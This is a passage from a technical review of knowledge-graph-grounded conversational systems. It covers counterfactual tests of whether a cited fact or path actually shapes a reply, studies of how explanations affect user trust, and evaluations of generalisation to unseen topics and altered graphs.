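1. Record the reply and the fact that the system cites for it.
2. Replace one item in that fact with another of the same type, keep everything else the same, and generate a new reply.
3. Restore the cited fact, change an uncited fact in the same way, and generate another reply.
4. Generate a reply with nothing changed, to see how much replies vary by chance.

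Suppose a user asks who directed *Nine Winters*, and the system cites (*Nine Winters*, directed_by, Mirela Tannock). The researcher replaces Tannock with Ilse Varga. For the control, they restore Tannock and change the film's genre from drama to comedy. The table gives invented results for 100 turns.

| What changed | Reply uses the new fact | Content changes in another way | Content stays the same |
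|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not applicable | 4 | 96 |
| An uncited fact | 3 | 7 | 90 |
| The cited fact | 62 | 14 | 24 |

In 62 turns, the reply followed the cited fact, as it would if it named Varga as the director, so these explanations pass the test. In 24 turns, the content stayed the same, so the reply didn't depend on the cited fact. The model may have relied on its training or found the same information elsewhere in the prompt. Someone has to read the other 14 replies, because leaving out the director and naming a third person are different failures.

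The control matters because some models react to any change in the prompt. Here, changing the cited fact altered 76 replies, while changing an uncited fact altered 10 and changing nothing altered 4. If changing an uncited fact had altered 70 replies, the citation would give the user little idea of which fact mattered. With only 100 turns, the figures are approximate. A result of 62, for example, is compatible with a true rate of about 52% to 71%.

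For the test to work, the researcher also has to change the reverse triple, (Mirela Tannock, directed, *Nine Winters*), if the graph contains it. Otherwise the model can still find the old answer. The conversation mustn't already contain the answer. The replacement should be believable, since a model may be right to reject an absurd one. Reporting results for well-known and obscure facts separately also helps, because a model is more likely to ignore the graph when it learned the answer in training.

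Researchers need two experiments to test a path. In the first, they change an edge and rerun the whole system to see whether the selector ends at a different vertex. In the second, they keep the selected sentence fixed and change only the earlier edges. AKGCM's reply could not change in the second experiment, because its generator never receives those edges. The path could therefore explain why the sentence was selected, but not why the reply was worded as it was.

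Canedo replaced whole sets of triples. Replacing those that didn't lead to the answer had almost no effect, as expected for a control. The effect of replacing all the triples depended on the instructions. When the prompt restricted models to the supplied facts, F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005. When it also allowed knowledge from training, F1 fell only to 0.231, not far below the 0.299 they scored with no triples.

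In the second case, the models still got answers right from memory when the prompt contained only irrelevant triples. A product that displayed those triples as the basis for its answers would give false explanations. Telling the model to use only the supplied facts makes such cases rarer, but it also stops the model from answering from memory when the graph lacks a needed fact.

### K2R's altered answers

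Because K2R generates its knowledge as text before it generates the reply, Adolphs and colleagues could edit the knowledge by hand. When they changed the date of the Dallas Cowboys' last playoff win from "2014" to "several years ago", the reply changed to match. When they changed it instead to "good chance next week", the reply was that K2R didn't know when the last win was, but that there was a good chance next week.

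In another conversation, they supplied the false claim that companies like Starbucks use huskies to deliver hot drinks in the Arctic, and the reply described huskies as delivery dogs for Starbucks.

Adolphs and colleagues picked these examples themselves and didn't change an uncited fact for comparison. Better evidence comes from their tests on conversations from a text adventure game, each ending with a question about what had happened earlier. In one version of K2R, the knowledge model hadn't been trained on such questions, so it usually supplied the wrong phrase. The replies contained the supplied phrase 99.4% of the time and the correct answer only 38.1% of the time. In at least 61% of cases, the reply repeated the supplied phrase and left out the correct answer, so the knowledge strongly influenced the wording even when it was wrong.

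In one game, a chameleon asked a farmer how he was, and Adolphs and colleagues gave K2R the single word "truck". K2R replied that the farmer was doing well but struggling to grow enough food for his family because the truck wasn't running. The supplied word explains why the reply mentions a truck, but K2R added the breakdown and the food shortage.

In *Question Generation in Knowledge-Driven Dialog*, Faille, Brabant and colleagues (2024) used the same order in a system that quizzes people about facts from Wikidata, where the model first writes a triple and then a question based on it. They call the triple a strong indicator of why the model asked the question. Their evidence is that the questions closely matched reference questions for the same triples, scoring between 0.73 and 0.78 out of 1 for shared wording.

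The triple and the question may match closely only because the earlier conversation led the model to both. Forcing the model to start from a different triple would show whether the question changes to match. This test is possible because the model produces the triple before the question, whereas a reason written after a reply can't have influenced that reply.

The triples are useful to developers even without that test. In one conversation, the user had just named Nevil Maskelyne, and the model generated the question "where was he buried?" Its triple shows that "he" referred to William Herschel, which the user couldn't have known. A rough automatic rule classed 29% to 36% of the pronouns in the model's questions as ambiguous in this way.

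### Removing parts of a graph

A researcher who doesn't know which fact to test, particularly if the system cites none, can remove the supplied facts one at a time and see which removals change the answer. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) does this for multiple-choice medical questions. The system extracts a graph from medical articles, finds the shortest path between the conditions named in a question, and turns the path into a short passage to guide the answer. It then answers the question again after removing a single vertex, edge or triple. The part whose removal most often changes the answer becomes the explanation.

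One question is whether a baby's condition is an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The baby has underdeveloped lungs caused by a lack of amniotic fluid, which resulted from missing kidneys. The path runs from underdeveloped lungs to persistent high blood pressure in the lungs of newborns, then to low amniotic fluid.

| Part removed | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | An association |
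| The vertex for high blood pressure in the lungs | A sequence |
| The relation between high blood pressure and low fluid | A sequence |
| The whole triple linking high blood pressure and low fluid | An association |

The system told the user that high blood pressure in the lungs was the most important condition for answering the question. But the correct answer is "a sequence", since doctors call this chain of effects the Potter sequence. The path had pushed the model towards a wrong answer, and removing part of it corrected the mistake. The explanation identified something that did influence the answer, but most users would take it as a reason to believe the answer.

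The last two rows of the table are also odd, because removing only the relation changed the answer, but removing the whole triple, including the relation, did not. The change may have been due to the gap in the text as much as to the missing fact. Replacing the relation instead of deleting it would help separate the two, as would having the model answer the question several times with nothing removed.

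Balanos and colleagues compared the three kinds of removal on questions from two medical and general exams. On the medical set, removing a triple had the largest effect in 57 of 128 examples, removing a vertex in 41 and an edge in 30. These counts don't measure how often removals changed the answer. Parts near the start of the path tended to matter more than later ones.

The method needed about 20 calls to the language model per question, while an earlier method that removed five tokens at a time needed more than 60. Twenty calls are too many for every turn of a live conversation, but a developer could use the method to check a sample of replies afterwards. The developer would also need a way to decide whether a reply had changed in substance, which is easy when the model chooses from four fixed options but harder when it makes a remark about a film.

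### Right answers by wrong paths

A system can also reach the right answer by a path that doesn't justify it. In *The Path Matters*, Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026) scored answers and paths separately for eight small language models. At each step, a model was given the edges leading from its current entity, chose one, and decided whether to stop. The entity where it stopped was its answer.

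They scored the path by edit distance, the number of edges to add, delete or replace to turn it into the reference path. Suppose the reference path goes from *The Paper Lighthouse* to its director and then to her other film. If a model reaches the same film through an actor who appeared in both, its answer is right, but both edges are wrong, so the edit distance is 2.

The two scores can be far apart. A program that had access to the answers and always took the shortest path to one was tested on 1,504 questions about a large graph. Its paths were on average 1.67 edits from the reference paths, which were only about 2.5 edges long. On 101 questions about a small family graph, the distance was 2.10 edits for paths averaging 2.6 edges.

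A model can also score higher than another on answers but lower on paths. On the family questions, Ministral 3 gave more right answers than Gemma 4 (94.1% against 91.1%), but Gemma 4's paths were closer to the reference (0.158 edits against 0.208). The difference in accuracy is only three questions, so it may be chance. On the larger set, showing Llama 3.1 one worked example raised its accuracy from 25.7% to 35.1%, while its paths got slightly worse.

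Hernandez and colleagues then let the three strongest models search more widely and write their own answers. The table shows how often the best path ended at a correct answer and how often the written answer was correct.

| Model | Paths kept at each step | Path ends at a right answer | Written answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 1 | 28.9% | 41.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3 | 15.2% | 30.7% |
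| Ministral 3 8B | 1 | 30.3% | 48.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3 | 25.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 | 54.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3 | 39.3% | 69.3% |

For at least 30% of the questions, Qwen3 with three paths gave the right answer even though its best path ended at a different entity. The answer may have come from the model's training, from one of the other two paths, or from an entity partway along the best path. In all three cases, the best path alone would explain the answer poorly to a user.

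The reference path isn't always the only good one, so a large edit distance from it doesn't prove that a path is wrong. These models are also small, and Hernandez and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning. The gap between path and answer could be smaller in the best current models, or it could be larger because they store more facts.

Sometimes every edge on the path is correct and the mistake is in a step that the path doesn't include. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, give the example of a question about which American directors have worked with winners of the Oscar for best actor. Many systems follow edges from the award to the actors and then to the directors, but let the language model decide from memory who is American. If the model wrongly keeps Tom Hooper, who is British,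 every edge on the path to his name will still be correct.

Their own system checks nationality in the graph too. They also propose a measure, the Knowledge-Grounded Rate, which distinguishes answers that came entirely from the graph, partly from it, or entirely from the model's memory. This works well for their system because a graph query normally produces the final list of names. If a language model writes the answer after reading the evidence, a record of its searches isn't enough to show that the answer depends on that evidence. A researcher still has to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes with it.

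A path that the system really used can still contain a false fact. *Bounded Path Context* (2026) notes this limit in its own system, whose stored paths can support an audit but don't guarantee a correct answer.

### Whether explanations help people judge answers

An explanation is useful if it helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using written explanations rather than graph paths. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, to hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

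Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either the model's full reasoning text, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The last column of the table shows how often people felt the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| Explanation | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | Felt it helped |
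|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | not applicable |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. The table only partly supports this. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people judged slightly better with it. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, while arguments for and against lowered it by about 7, the best result in the study. Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences of 4 or 7 points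 could easily be due to chance.

The last column bears more directly on graph explanations. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after seeing R1's answers, so they can't describe how R1 worked. But people rated them the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and rated R1's own reasoning text the least helpful. If people can't recognise a faithful explanation of a physics answer, there is little reason to think they could recognise one in a path through a film graph. Even when people rate a path highly, it still needs to be tested by changing the facts.

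*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found a more encouraging result with information about sources. Crowdworkers saw two answers to the same query, one of which had been made worse by using less relevant passages or none. They chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing an explanation of each. The explanations listed the supporting passages, linked individual statements to their sources, or pointed out what an answer had left out. Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them.

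The explanations in this study were always truthful and described the worse answer bluntly. One was a warning that the response had no traceable origin, which comes close to telling people which answer to choose. The result shows that honest warnings can work, but not that people could detect a misleading explanation. Six of the 21 participants completed every set of questions, and so made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

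Some workers ignored the sources when a query asked for an opinion. One wrote that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". Much conversation about films is subjective, so a user who asks whether *Nine Winters* is any good may not care much about the path to a review.

A study of graph paths would need to include errors that a path can hide, such as a review of a different film also called *Nine Winters*. One group of participants could see only the reply, a second the reply and its path, and a third the reply and a path that also gave each film's year and the source of the review. The researchers could count how often each group noticed the mistake and how often it rejected correct replies.

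## Testing how the system does beyond its training data

Designers also claimed that a system with a knowledge graph better handles people, films and topics missing from its training data. Researchers have tested this by training on less data, changing the subject of the conversations, leaving some topics out of training, and altering the graph.

### Training on less data

Liu and colleagues trained AKGCM on progressively smaller samples of the film conversations, from all 34,486 pairs of messages and replies down to about 3,400. As the samples shrank, BiDAF+G, which reads the background text without a graph, got worse much faster than AKGCM. The researchers attributed this difference to the graph's structure. That is plausible, because the graph's edges leave the selector fewer options to choose between, so it has less to learn.

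However, AKGCM has another advantage over BiDAF+G. It adds up three scores, only one of which comes from BiDAF. The other two, which BiDAF+G lacks, can compensate when BiDAF has had too little training. Training AKGCM on the same tenth of the data with its edges redirected would show whether the connections themselves made the difference.

Either way, this tests data efficiency, not out-of-distribution performance, because the test conversations stayed the same. Sun, Ren and Ren (2023), in *Generative Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogues*, count 858 topics in this dataset, so even the smallest training set would average about four pairs per film. Many of the test films probably still appeared in the training data. The graph also kept all its sentences about every film, and the system could learn from fairly few examples that replies in this dataset mostly copy the background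 text.

### From films to books and music

Moon and colleagues made a larger change, training DialKG Walker on conversations about films and testing it on conversations about books and music. The table compares DialKG Walker with the sequence model, which predicts a path as a string of entities.

| Test subject | System | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 | Recall@25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Sequence model | 3.0% | 23.4% | 38.5% | 55.5% |
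| Films | DialKG Walker | 7.8% | 27.9% | 40.4% | 58.6% |
| Books | Sequence model | 2.9% | 35.1% | 50.6% | 64.2% |
| Books | DialKG Walker | 13.5% | 39.5% | 52.6% | 64.8% |
| Music | Sequence model | 1.5% | 19.7% | 34.9% | 49.4% |
| Music | DialKG Walker | 5.3% | 19.7% | 28.8% | 38.0% |

On books, DialKG Walker put the right entity first more than four times as often as the sequence model. On music it also led at k = 1, but the two were level at k = 5 and DialKG Walker was well behind at larger k. It may have fallen behind because it drops branches whose relations look unpromising. If people follow different relations when they talk about music, a model trained on films will drop some of the right ones.

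The music conversations were also casual chat, whereas the film conversations were recommendations. The earlier turns seem to have hurt the model's performance on music, because a version that did not use them did better at every k, reaching 33.0% at k = 10. On books, the earlier turns made little difference.

DialKG Walker was trained on films but scored higher on books (13.5%) than on films (7.8%). The book conversations were probably easier to predict, since the sequence model's recall@5 also rose, from 23.4% to 35.1%. The table therefore doesn't show how much DialKG Walker lost by moving to a new subject. To measure that loss, a researcher would need to train a second model on books and test it on the same book conversations. The film-trained model would have lost almost nothing if the second model scored 14%, but half if it scored 27%.

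Moon and colleagues trained models on books alone and on sport alone, and reported their recall@5 for different amounts of data, but did not do this for music. They found that adding a fairly small number of conversations about the new subject helped a lot. The best method trained on both subjects at once, with an extra component that encouraged the model to learn patterns common to both.

DialKG Walker's vectors for entities and relations came from a graph that already covered books and music, so only the conversations in the test were new. Moon and colleagues think these vectors let the model transfer what it learned, because the relations for a film's writer and a book's author had similar vectors and what the model learned from one carried over to the other. A film added to the graph later would have no vector until someone retrained them.

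### Seen and unseen topics

Wizard of Wikipedia includes a test on new topics. In each conversation, one person, the wizard, can consult Wikipedia, and the other is curious about the topic. The test set has 965 conversations on topics that also occur in the training set and 968 on topics that don't. The second group covers only 58 topics, with about 17 conversations each, so a system that happens to do well on a few of them can score much higher.

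The table gives F1, which here measures how many words a reply shares with the one the wizard wrote. Most of the figures come from *Knowledge Enhanced Fine-Tuning for Better Handling Unseen Entities in Dialogue Generation* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which presents KE-Blender. The ZRKGC row comes from *Zero-Resource Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), and the GenKS row comes from Sun and colleagues. All of these systems use Wikipedia text instead of a graph of facts.

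| System | Text supplied for the reply | F1, seen topics | F1, unseen topics | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKT | yes | 19.3 | 16.1 | 3.2 |
| KnowledGPT | yes | 22.0 | 20.5 | 1.5 |
| DRD | yes | 19.3 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| GenKS | yes | 22.9 | 22.7 | 0.2 |
| ZRKGC | yes | 18.7 | 18.6 | 0.1 |
| Blender trained with text | yes | 18.4 | 17.8 | 0.6 |
| Blender trained without text | no | 16.5 | 12.9 | 3.6 |
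| KE-Blender | no | 17.0 | 16.7 | 0.3 |
| Repeating the user's last message | no | 13.8 | 13.7 | 0.1 |

A small drop in score beyond the training data is evidence of generalisation only if the score itself is good. A system that just repeats the user's last message, for example, loses only 0.1 points, because repeating takes no knowledge of any topic.

A large drop could mean that the unseen topics are harder to talk about. ZRKGC helps check this because it was trained on none of the Wizard of Wikipedia training conversations, so both groups of topics were equally new to it. It scored 18.7 and 18.6, so the two groups seem about equally hard by this measure. SKT's loss of 3.2 points is therefore more likely to come from fitting the training topics too closely.

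The Blender results support the claim that outside knowledge helps with new topics. Cui and colleagues took Blender, a conversational model already trained on 1.5 billion Reddit examples, and trained one copy on Wizard of Wikipedia without the text and another with it. The copy trained without the text lost 3.6 points on unseen topics, while the copy trained with it lost 0.6. The second copy still lost only 0.8 when they withheld the text at test time, so part of the benefit may have come from training with the text rather than from having it for each reply. However, the second copy's perplexity rose more on unseen topics without the text (4.1) than with it (2.5).

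The differences are larger for sentence selection. For each reply, the wizard chose one sentence from about 60, and Sun and colleagues compare how often 11 systems chose the same one. CoLV matched the wizard's choice 30.1% of the time on seen topics and 18.9% on unseen ones, and SKT fell from 26.8% to 18.3%. Three systems did better on the unseen topics: GenKS (34.2% to 36.6%), DIALKI (32.9% to 35.5%) and a system that builds a graph from the documents (29.4% to 30.8%).

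All three consider the candidate sentences together, while many of the others judge each one separately. This should help with new topics, because a sentence that begins "This work led to their" is hard to interpret without the ones before it. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the sentences, GenKS lost 2.4 points on seen topics and 3.3 on unseen ones. But a version that judged each sentence separately, using the same pre-trained language model, BART, scored 29.8% on seen topics and 29.7% on unseen ones, so it had almost no drop from seen to unseen topics either. The language model may therefore explain the lack of a drop, while reading the sentences together explains the higher scores. A graph isn't necessary for either, since GenKS and DIALKI did better without one.

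### Representing an entity by its type

A model that learns a separate vector for each name from conversations will have trouble with rare names. In the music conversations collected for *Flexible End-to-End Dialogue System for Knowledge Grounded Conversation*, 82% of the entities occurred fewer than three times. The paper's system, GenDS, avoids the problem by learning about entity types instead.

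GenDS first replaces each name in the message with its type, so a request for songs by Jay becomes a request for songs by a person. It then retrieves the facts about Jay. When it reaches a point in the reply where a name belongs, it gives each entity in those facts the score

score = r × f × u

where r measures how well the entity's type and its relation to Jay suit the message, and f and u depend on what GenDS has written so far. Suppose two of Jay's songs both have r = 0.8 and u = 0.9, but GenDS has just named the first, so f is 0.1 for that song and 0.5 for the other. Their scores are 0.072 and 0.36, and GenDS names the second song. It can do this even if neither title appeared in its training conversations.

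The method discards information about individual entities. Two songs by the same singer have the same type and relation, so r can't show which one the user would prefer. DialKG Walker uses vectors for individual entities, which could help predict that preference, but it needs a trained vector for every new song.

EARL (Entity-Agnostic Representation Learning) developed the idea further in 2021. It represents an entity by a category inferred from the conversation and from the relations around the entity in the graph. A new film with a director, a cast and a genre would therefore resemble other films as soon as someone added it. Sheikhi and colleagues applied the same principle to a language model's prompt when they replaced names with labels such as Film1.

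### KE-Blender: learning to guess what a word means

KE-Blender uses outside knowledge only during training. Cui and colleagues wanted it to cope when a knowledge store has no entry for something the user mentions. In their example, a user tells Blender they have tested positive for COVID-19, a term newer than Blender's training data. Blender replies that this is great news, apparently because of the word "positive".

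People can often guess roughly what an unfamiliar word means. Someone who hears a colleague talk about submitting a paper to EMNLP can infer that EMNLP is a conference or a journal. KE-Blender practises this in two ways while it learns to reply:

- Cui and colleagues hide the topic word in a message, and the model has to write the word's Wikipedia definition from the words around it.
- The model rewrites a message with a broader term in place of the topic word, such as "ball game" for "bowling". The broader terms come from WordNet, a database of relations between words.

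The model trains on the sum of three losses, one for replies, one for definitions and one for broader terms. Each loss falls as the model gives the correct words a higher probability.

Without any text at reply time, KE-Blender scored an F1 of 16.7 on unseen topics, against 12.9 for Blender. Human judges gave its replies 1.62 out of 2 for how knowledgeable they were, compared with 1.37 for Blender and 1.63 for the version of Blender that received the text. Removing either exercise lowered F1 by less than half a point, so each gave most of the benefit by itself.

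Cui and colleagues also collected 407 messages on 40 topics trending on Reddit in 2021. The table gives perplexity, so lower is better. The second and third columns show results for the copy of Blender trained with text.

| Wikipedia entry found | Blender, given the entry | Blender, no entry | KE-Blender, given the entry | KE-Blender, no entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (47.9% of cases) | 62.2 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
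| Wrong one (24.8%) | 66.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 51.1 |
| Right one (27.3%) | 57.6 | 56.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

Nearly half the topics had no entry. Supplying the right entry didn't improve perplexity, and supplying a wrong one made it much worse. The right entry may still have made replies more informative, which perplexity doesn't measure directly. The harm from wrong entries gives designers a reason to supply nothing when the link between a name and its entry is doubtful.

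However, KE-Blender gives up the other claimed benefit, because it looks nothing up and so has no fact or path to show the user. Its guesses from context are also vague. When asked which films Elvis Presley acted in, KE-Blender replied that he was in a lot of them, while the versions with the text named *Jailhouse Rock*.

### ZRKGC and PLUG: learning from ordinary conversations

Datasets such as Wizard of Wikipedia are expensive because people have to record which knowledge they used. ZRKGC learns without those records. Its designers took about 840,000 Reddit conversations and 77 million sentences from Wikipedia, with nothing to link the two. For each reply, a search engine finds the ten Wikipedia sentences most similar to it. The model then estimates how likely each one is to lie behind the reply:

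P(k | C, R) = P(k | C) × P(R | C, k) ÷ total

Here k is a sentence, C is the conversation so far and R is the reply. P(k | C) is how relevant the sentence looks from the conversation alone, and P(R | C, k) is how probable the reply would be if the speaker had the sentence in mind. The total is the sum of P(k | C) × P(R | C, k) over all the candidate sentences. Suppose two sentences look equally relevant, at 0.5 each, but the reply has a probability of 0.02 given the first and 0.005 given the second. The first then gets 0.010 ÷ 0.0125, or 0.8, and the second gets 0.2.

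Training alternates between improving these estimates and improving the model that writes replies. ZRKGC also estimates how much of the sentence each reply expresses, since many Reddit replies use little or no outside knowledge. When it replies to a user, it has no finished reply to search with, so it ranks sentences using the conversation alone.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested whether ZRKGC works across datasets as well as topics. They trained a copy of DRD on each of three collections and tested it on the other two, where it always did much worse. ZRKGC, trained on none of the collections, did about as well on each as the copy of DRD trained on that collection. Moon and colleagues' music test lacked a comparison like this with a system trained on the target data, which shows what such a system can achieve. The weakness of Li, Xu and colleagues' test is that it uses F1, which rewards shared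 words. When judges compared ZRKGC with DRD on unseen topics, they rated the relevance of the knowledge in the replies at only 1.18 and 1.14 out of 2.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation with a Unified Knowledge Representation*, were more interested in moving between kinds of knowledge source. A system built around a film graph can't easily use encyclopedia articles. Their system, PLUG, retrieves from graphs, tables or documents and converts the results to short pieces of text, usually triples. They first train it on OpenDialKG and about 321,000 Reddit turns matched with triples from DBpedia, a graph based on Wikipedia. It can then be trained further on a particular dataset.

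This preparation helped most when there were few conversations to learn from. When neither model had been trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, judges rated the knowledge in PLUG's replies at 1.25 out of 2, compared with 0.98 for T5, the language model that PLUG is built on. After both had trained on 50 conversations, the ratings were 1.39 and 1.31.

With the full training set, PLUG did not reduce the drop on unseen topics. The table shows ROUGE-L.

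| System | Seen topics | Unseen topics | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, no knowledge | 18.0 | 15.4 | 2.6 |
| T5, retrieved triples | 21.8 | 19.2 | 2.6 |
| PLUG, retrieved triples | 22.3 | 19.5 | 2.8 |
| PLUG, correct triples | 31.1 | 29.0 | 2.1 |

Knowledge raised both scores by similar amounts, which conflicts with the Blender results, where it cut the drop from 3.6 to 0.6. The two studies used different language models, forms of knowledge and measures, so we can't tell which difference matters. Retrieving the right facts mattered far more than extra preparation in the PLUG study, where correct triples raised the score on unseen topics by 9.5 points and PLUG's preparation raised it by 0.3.

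The result was starker in film recommendation, where PLUG, given no outside knowledge, included the film the person had recommended in 3.7% of its replies. Adding similar films from DBpedia lowered this to 0.8%, whereas supplying the right film raised it to 84.3%. A common text format lets a system use a new graph, but the system still needs a good way to choose relevant information from it.

### When the graph changes

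All these tests change the conversations but keep the knowledge the same. In DyKgChat, Tuan and colleagues instead kept the conversations the same and altered the graph. Before each word, their system, Qadpt, chooses between an ordinary text-generating network and one that follows several edges through the graph. It adapted to altered graphs better than the earlier conversation models in their comparison.

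The more useful of DyKgChat's two measures counts replies that change to an entity that fits the new graph. But it covers only entities, so a reply could name a character's new enemy and still describe the relationship wrongly.

Some designs, such as CCM and RHO, are bound to have trouble with this test because they use vectors that TransE calculated from an earlier version of the graph. If a developer changes a triple without recalculating the vectors, they still reflect the old fact. A system that supplies triples as text avoids this problem, although detachment can still occur.

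### When the graph has gaps

Deleting a triple also changes the graph, but the right response is less obvious. If no triple connects Mirela Tannock with *The Salt Road*, the claim that she directed it may be false, or the triple may just be missing. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (Li and Song, 2026) proves that no strict rule based only on the graph can handle both cases. The graph looks the same either way, so the rule must give the same verdict, and it will sometimes either reject a true claim or accept a false one. A better search of the same graph can't help, because the graph doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

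They propose separating claims that the graph supports from those it contradicts, those it neither supports nor contradicts, and those that its relations can't express. A system can then adjust the language model's own probabilities:

new probability = old probability × e^(−λE) ÷ total

E is a penalty for poor agreement with the graph, λ sets how much the graph counts, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a user asks what else Tannock has directed, and the model gives *The Salt Road* a probability of 0.6 and *Nine Winters* 0.4. The graph supports only *Nine Winters*, so the penalty is 1 for *The Salt Road* and 0 for *Nine Winters*. With λ = 1, the probabilities become 0.36 for *The Salt Road* and 0.64 for *Nine Winters*. With λ = 3, they become 0.07 and 0.93. A strict rule would permanently exclude *The Salt Road* by setting its probability to 0.

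The right λ depends on how complete the graph is. A shop's list of its own products may be nearly complete, so a product missing from it probably doesn't exist, but a film graph deserves less trust. Li and Song also want a larger penalty for claims that conflict with the graph than for claims missing from it, and they want the system to be able to search again or decline to answer.

This is a theory without experiments, and real language models don't provide reliable probabilities for every claim. But it implies that a test that deletes triples should not count every unsupported statement as false. The test should record whether the system makes up an answer, gives a true one from its training, or responds that it has no answer.

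### Why "unseen" topics may be familiar

A topic missing from the Wizard of Wikipedia training set is hardly new to a current language model, because it has a Wikipedia article, and Wikipedia is a standard source of training text. Blender already showed signs of this problem. Cui and colleagues gave KE-Blender a message with the name of Instagram's owner hidden, and it wrote a correct definition of Facebook that was not in its Wizard of Wikipedia training data.

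Liu, Patwary and colleagues (2022) provide stronger evidence in *Multi-Stage Prompting for Knowledgeable Dialogue Generation*. They prompted language models of several sizes with a few examples from the Wizard of Wikipedia training set to write a relevant fact from memory for each conversation. People then rated how correct the facts were, from 1 to 4.

| Parameters | Seen topics | Unseen topics | Difference |
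|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 3.71 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| 357 million | 3.80 | 3.56 | 0.24 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.90 | 3.72 | 0.18 |
| 530 billion | 3.96 | 3.94 | 0.02 |

The difference almost disappeared in the largest model. The most likely explanation is that these topics appeared in the general training text of all the models, and the largest retained the most about them. The study doesn't prove this, because nobody searched the training text for the topics. For another dataset, based on web searches, the researchers found very few overlapping passages, but they compared the test with their store of example conversations, not with the text the models were trained on.

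Larger models also know the answers to many public test questions. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) gave ten language models questions that need several facts. Without retrieval, the models' average F1 was 31.3 on one well-known set and 37.3 on another. Some of that score may come from guessing, but a system that answered those questions correctly would get credit for using its graph when it may not have needed one.

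A model may already have learned the facts behind a test, or it may have been trained on the test conversations themselves, which have been public for years. In either case, a small drop in performance from seen to unseen topics no longer shows that the system can handle new material.

### A test with altered and invented facts

A better test would use facts that no model could have learned, as Mandarapu and Kunkunuru did with made-up drugs and diseases. To test a conversational model, a researcher could invent several hundred films, people and reviews, and connect them in a graph with roughly as many edges per vertex as a real one. The invented names must not contain clues to the facts, unlike real drug names, whose endings do.

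Invented films test whether a system can use new knowledge, but not whether it will use a fact that contradicts what it learned in training. Testing this requires real films with altered facts, such as a different director for *Jaws*. The table shows four versions of the graph for a user who asks who directed a film.

| Version of the graph | Good reply | Error to count |
|---|---|---|
| Invented film, director included | Names the director | Names someone else |
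| Same film, director replaced | Names the new director | Names the old one |
| Same film, director deleted | Tells the user it doesn't know | Invents a name |
| Real film, director replaced | Names the new director, perhaps noting the conflict | Names the real one without comment |

For the last row, the instructions should tell the model to treat the graph as correct, for example by saying that the conversation takes place in a fictional world. Without that instruction, the test would reward the model for trusting the graph without good reason.

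The researcher should run the no-knowledge comparison first and discard any questions about invented films that a model gets right more often than chance. The researcher should also keep the facts private and write new ones for each round, because published test questions can end up in later training data.

The test should present its questions through conversation. Handa and Azad had a simulated user reveal each of 750 questions one clue at a time. Averaged over seven retrieval methods, F1 fell by 11.7% when the system searched with everything the user had written, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest message. HippoRAG2, a graph method, was the best on complete questions but lost the most, falling by 6.8 points from an average of 50.6. The real losses may be larger, because Handa and Azad scored each conversation by its best answer, and a longer conversation gives a system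 more attempts.

Their method also shows where a loss in performance comes from. They tested the system on the original question, then with all the clues in a single message, and then with the clues spread over several turns. A drop between the first and second versions means the new wording caused trouble, and a further drop in the third means the system had difficulty combining turns. The same comparison would work with invented films.

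The size of the test set also matters. If a system gets about 80% of replies right, its scores on two separate sets of 200 conversations could differ by nearly 8 percentage points by chance. Testing every version of the graph on the same conversations reduces this problem, as does drawing those conversations from many films rather than from a small number of topics, such as the 58 in Wizard of Wikipedia.

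Finally, the researcher should compare how well the system does with the altered and invented facts in a graph and in ordinary prose, once giving it the right facts and once making it search the whole collection. The graph's structure is most likely to help when the system has to find the right facts among thousands of others.
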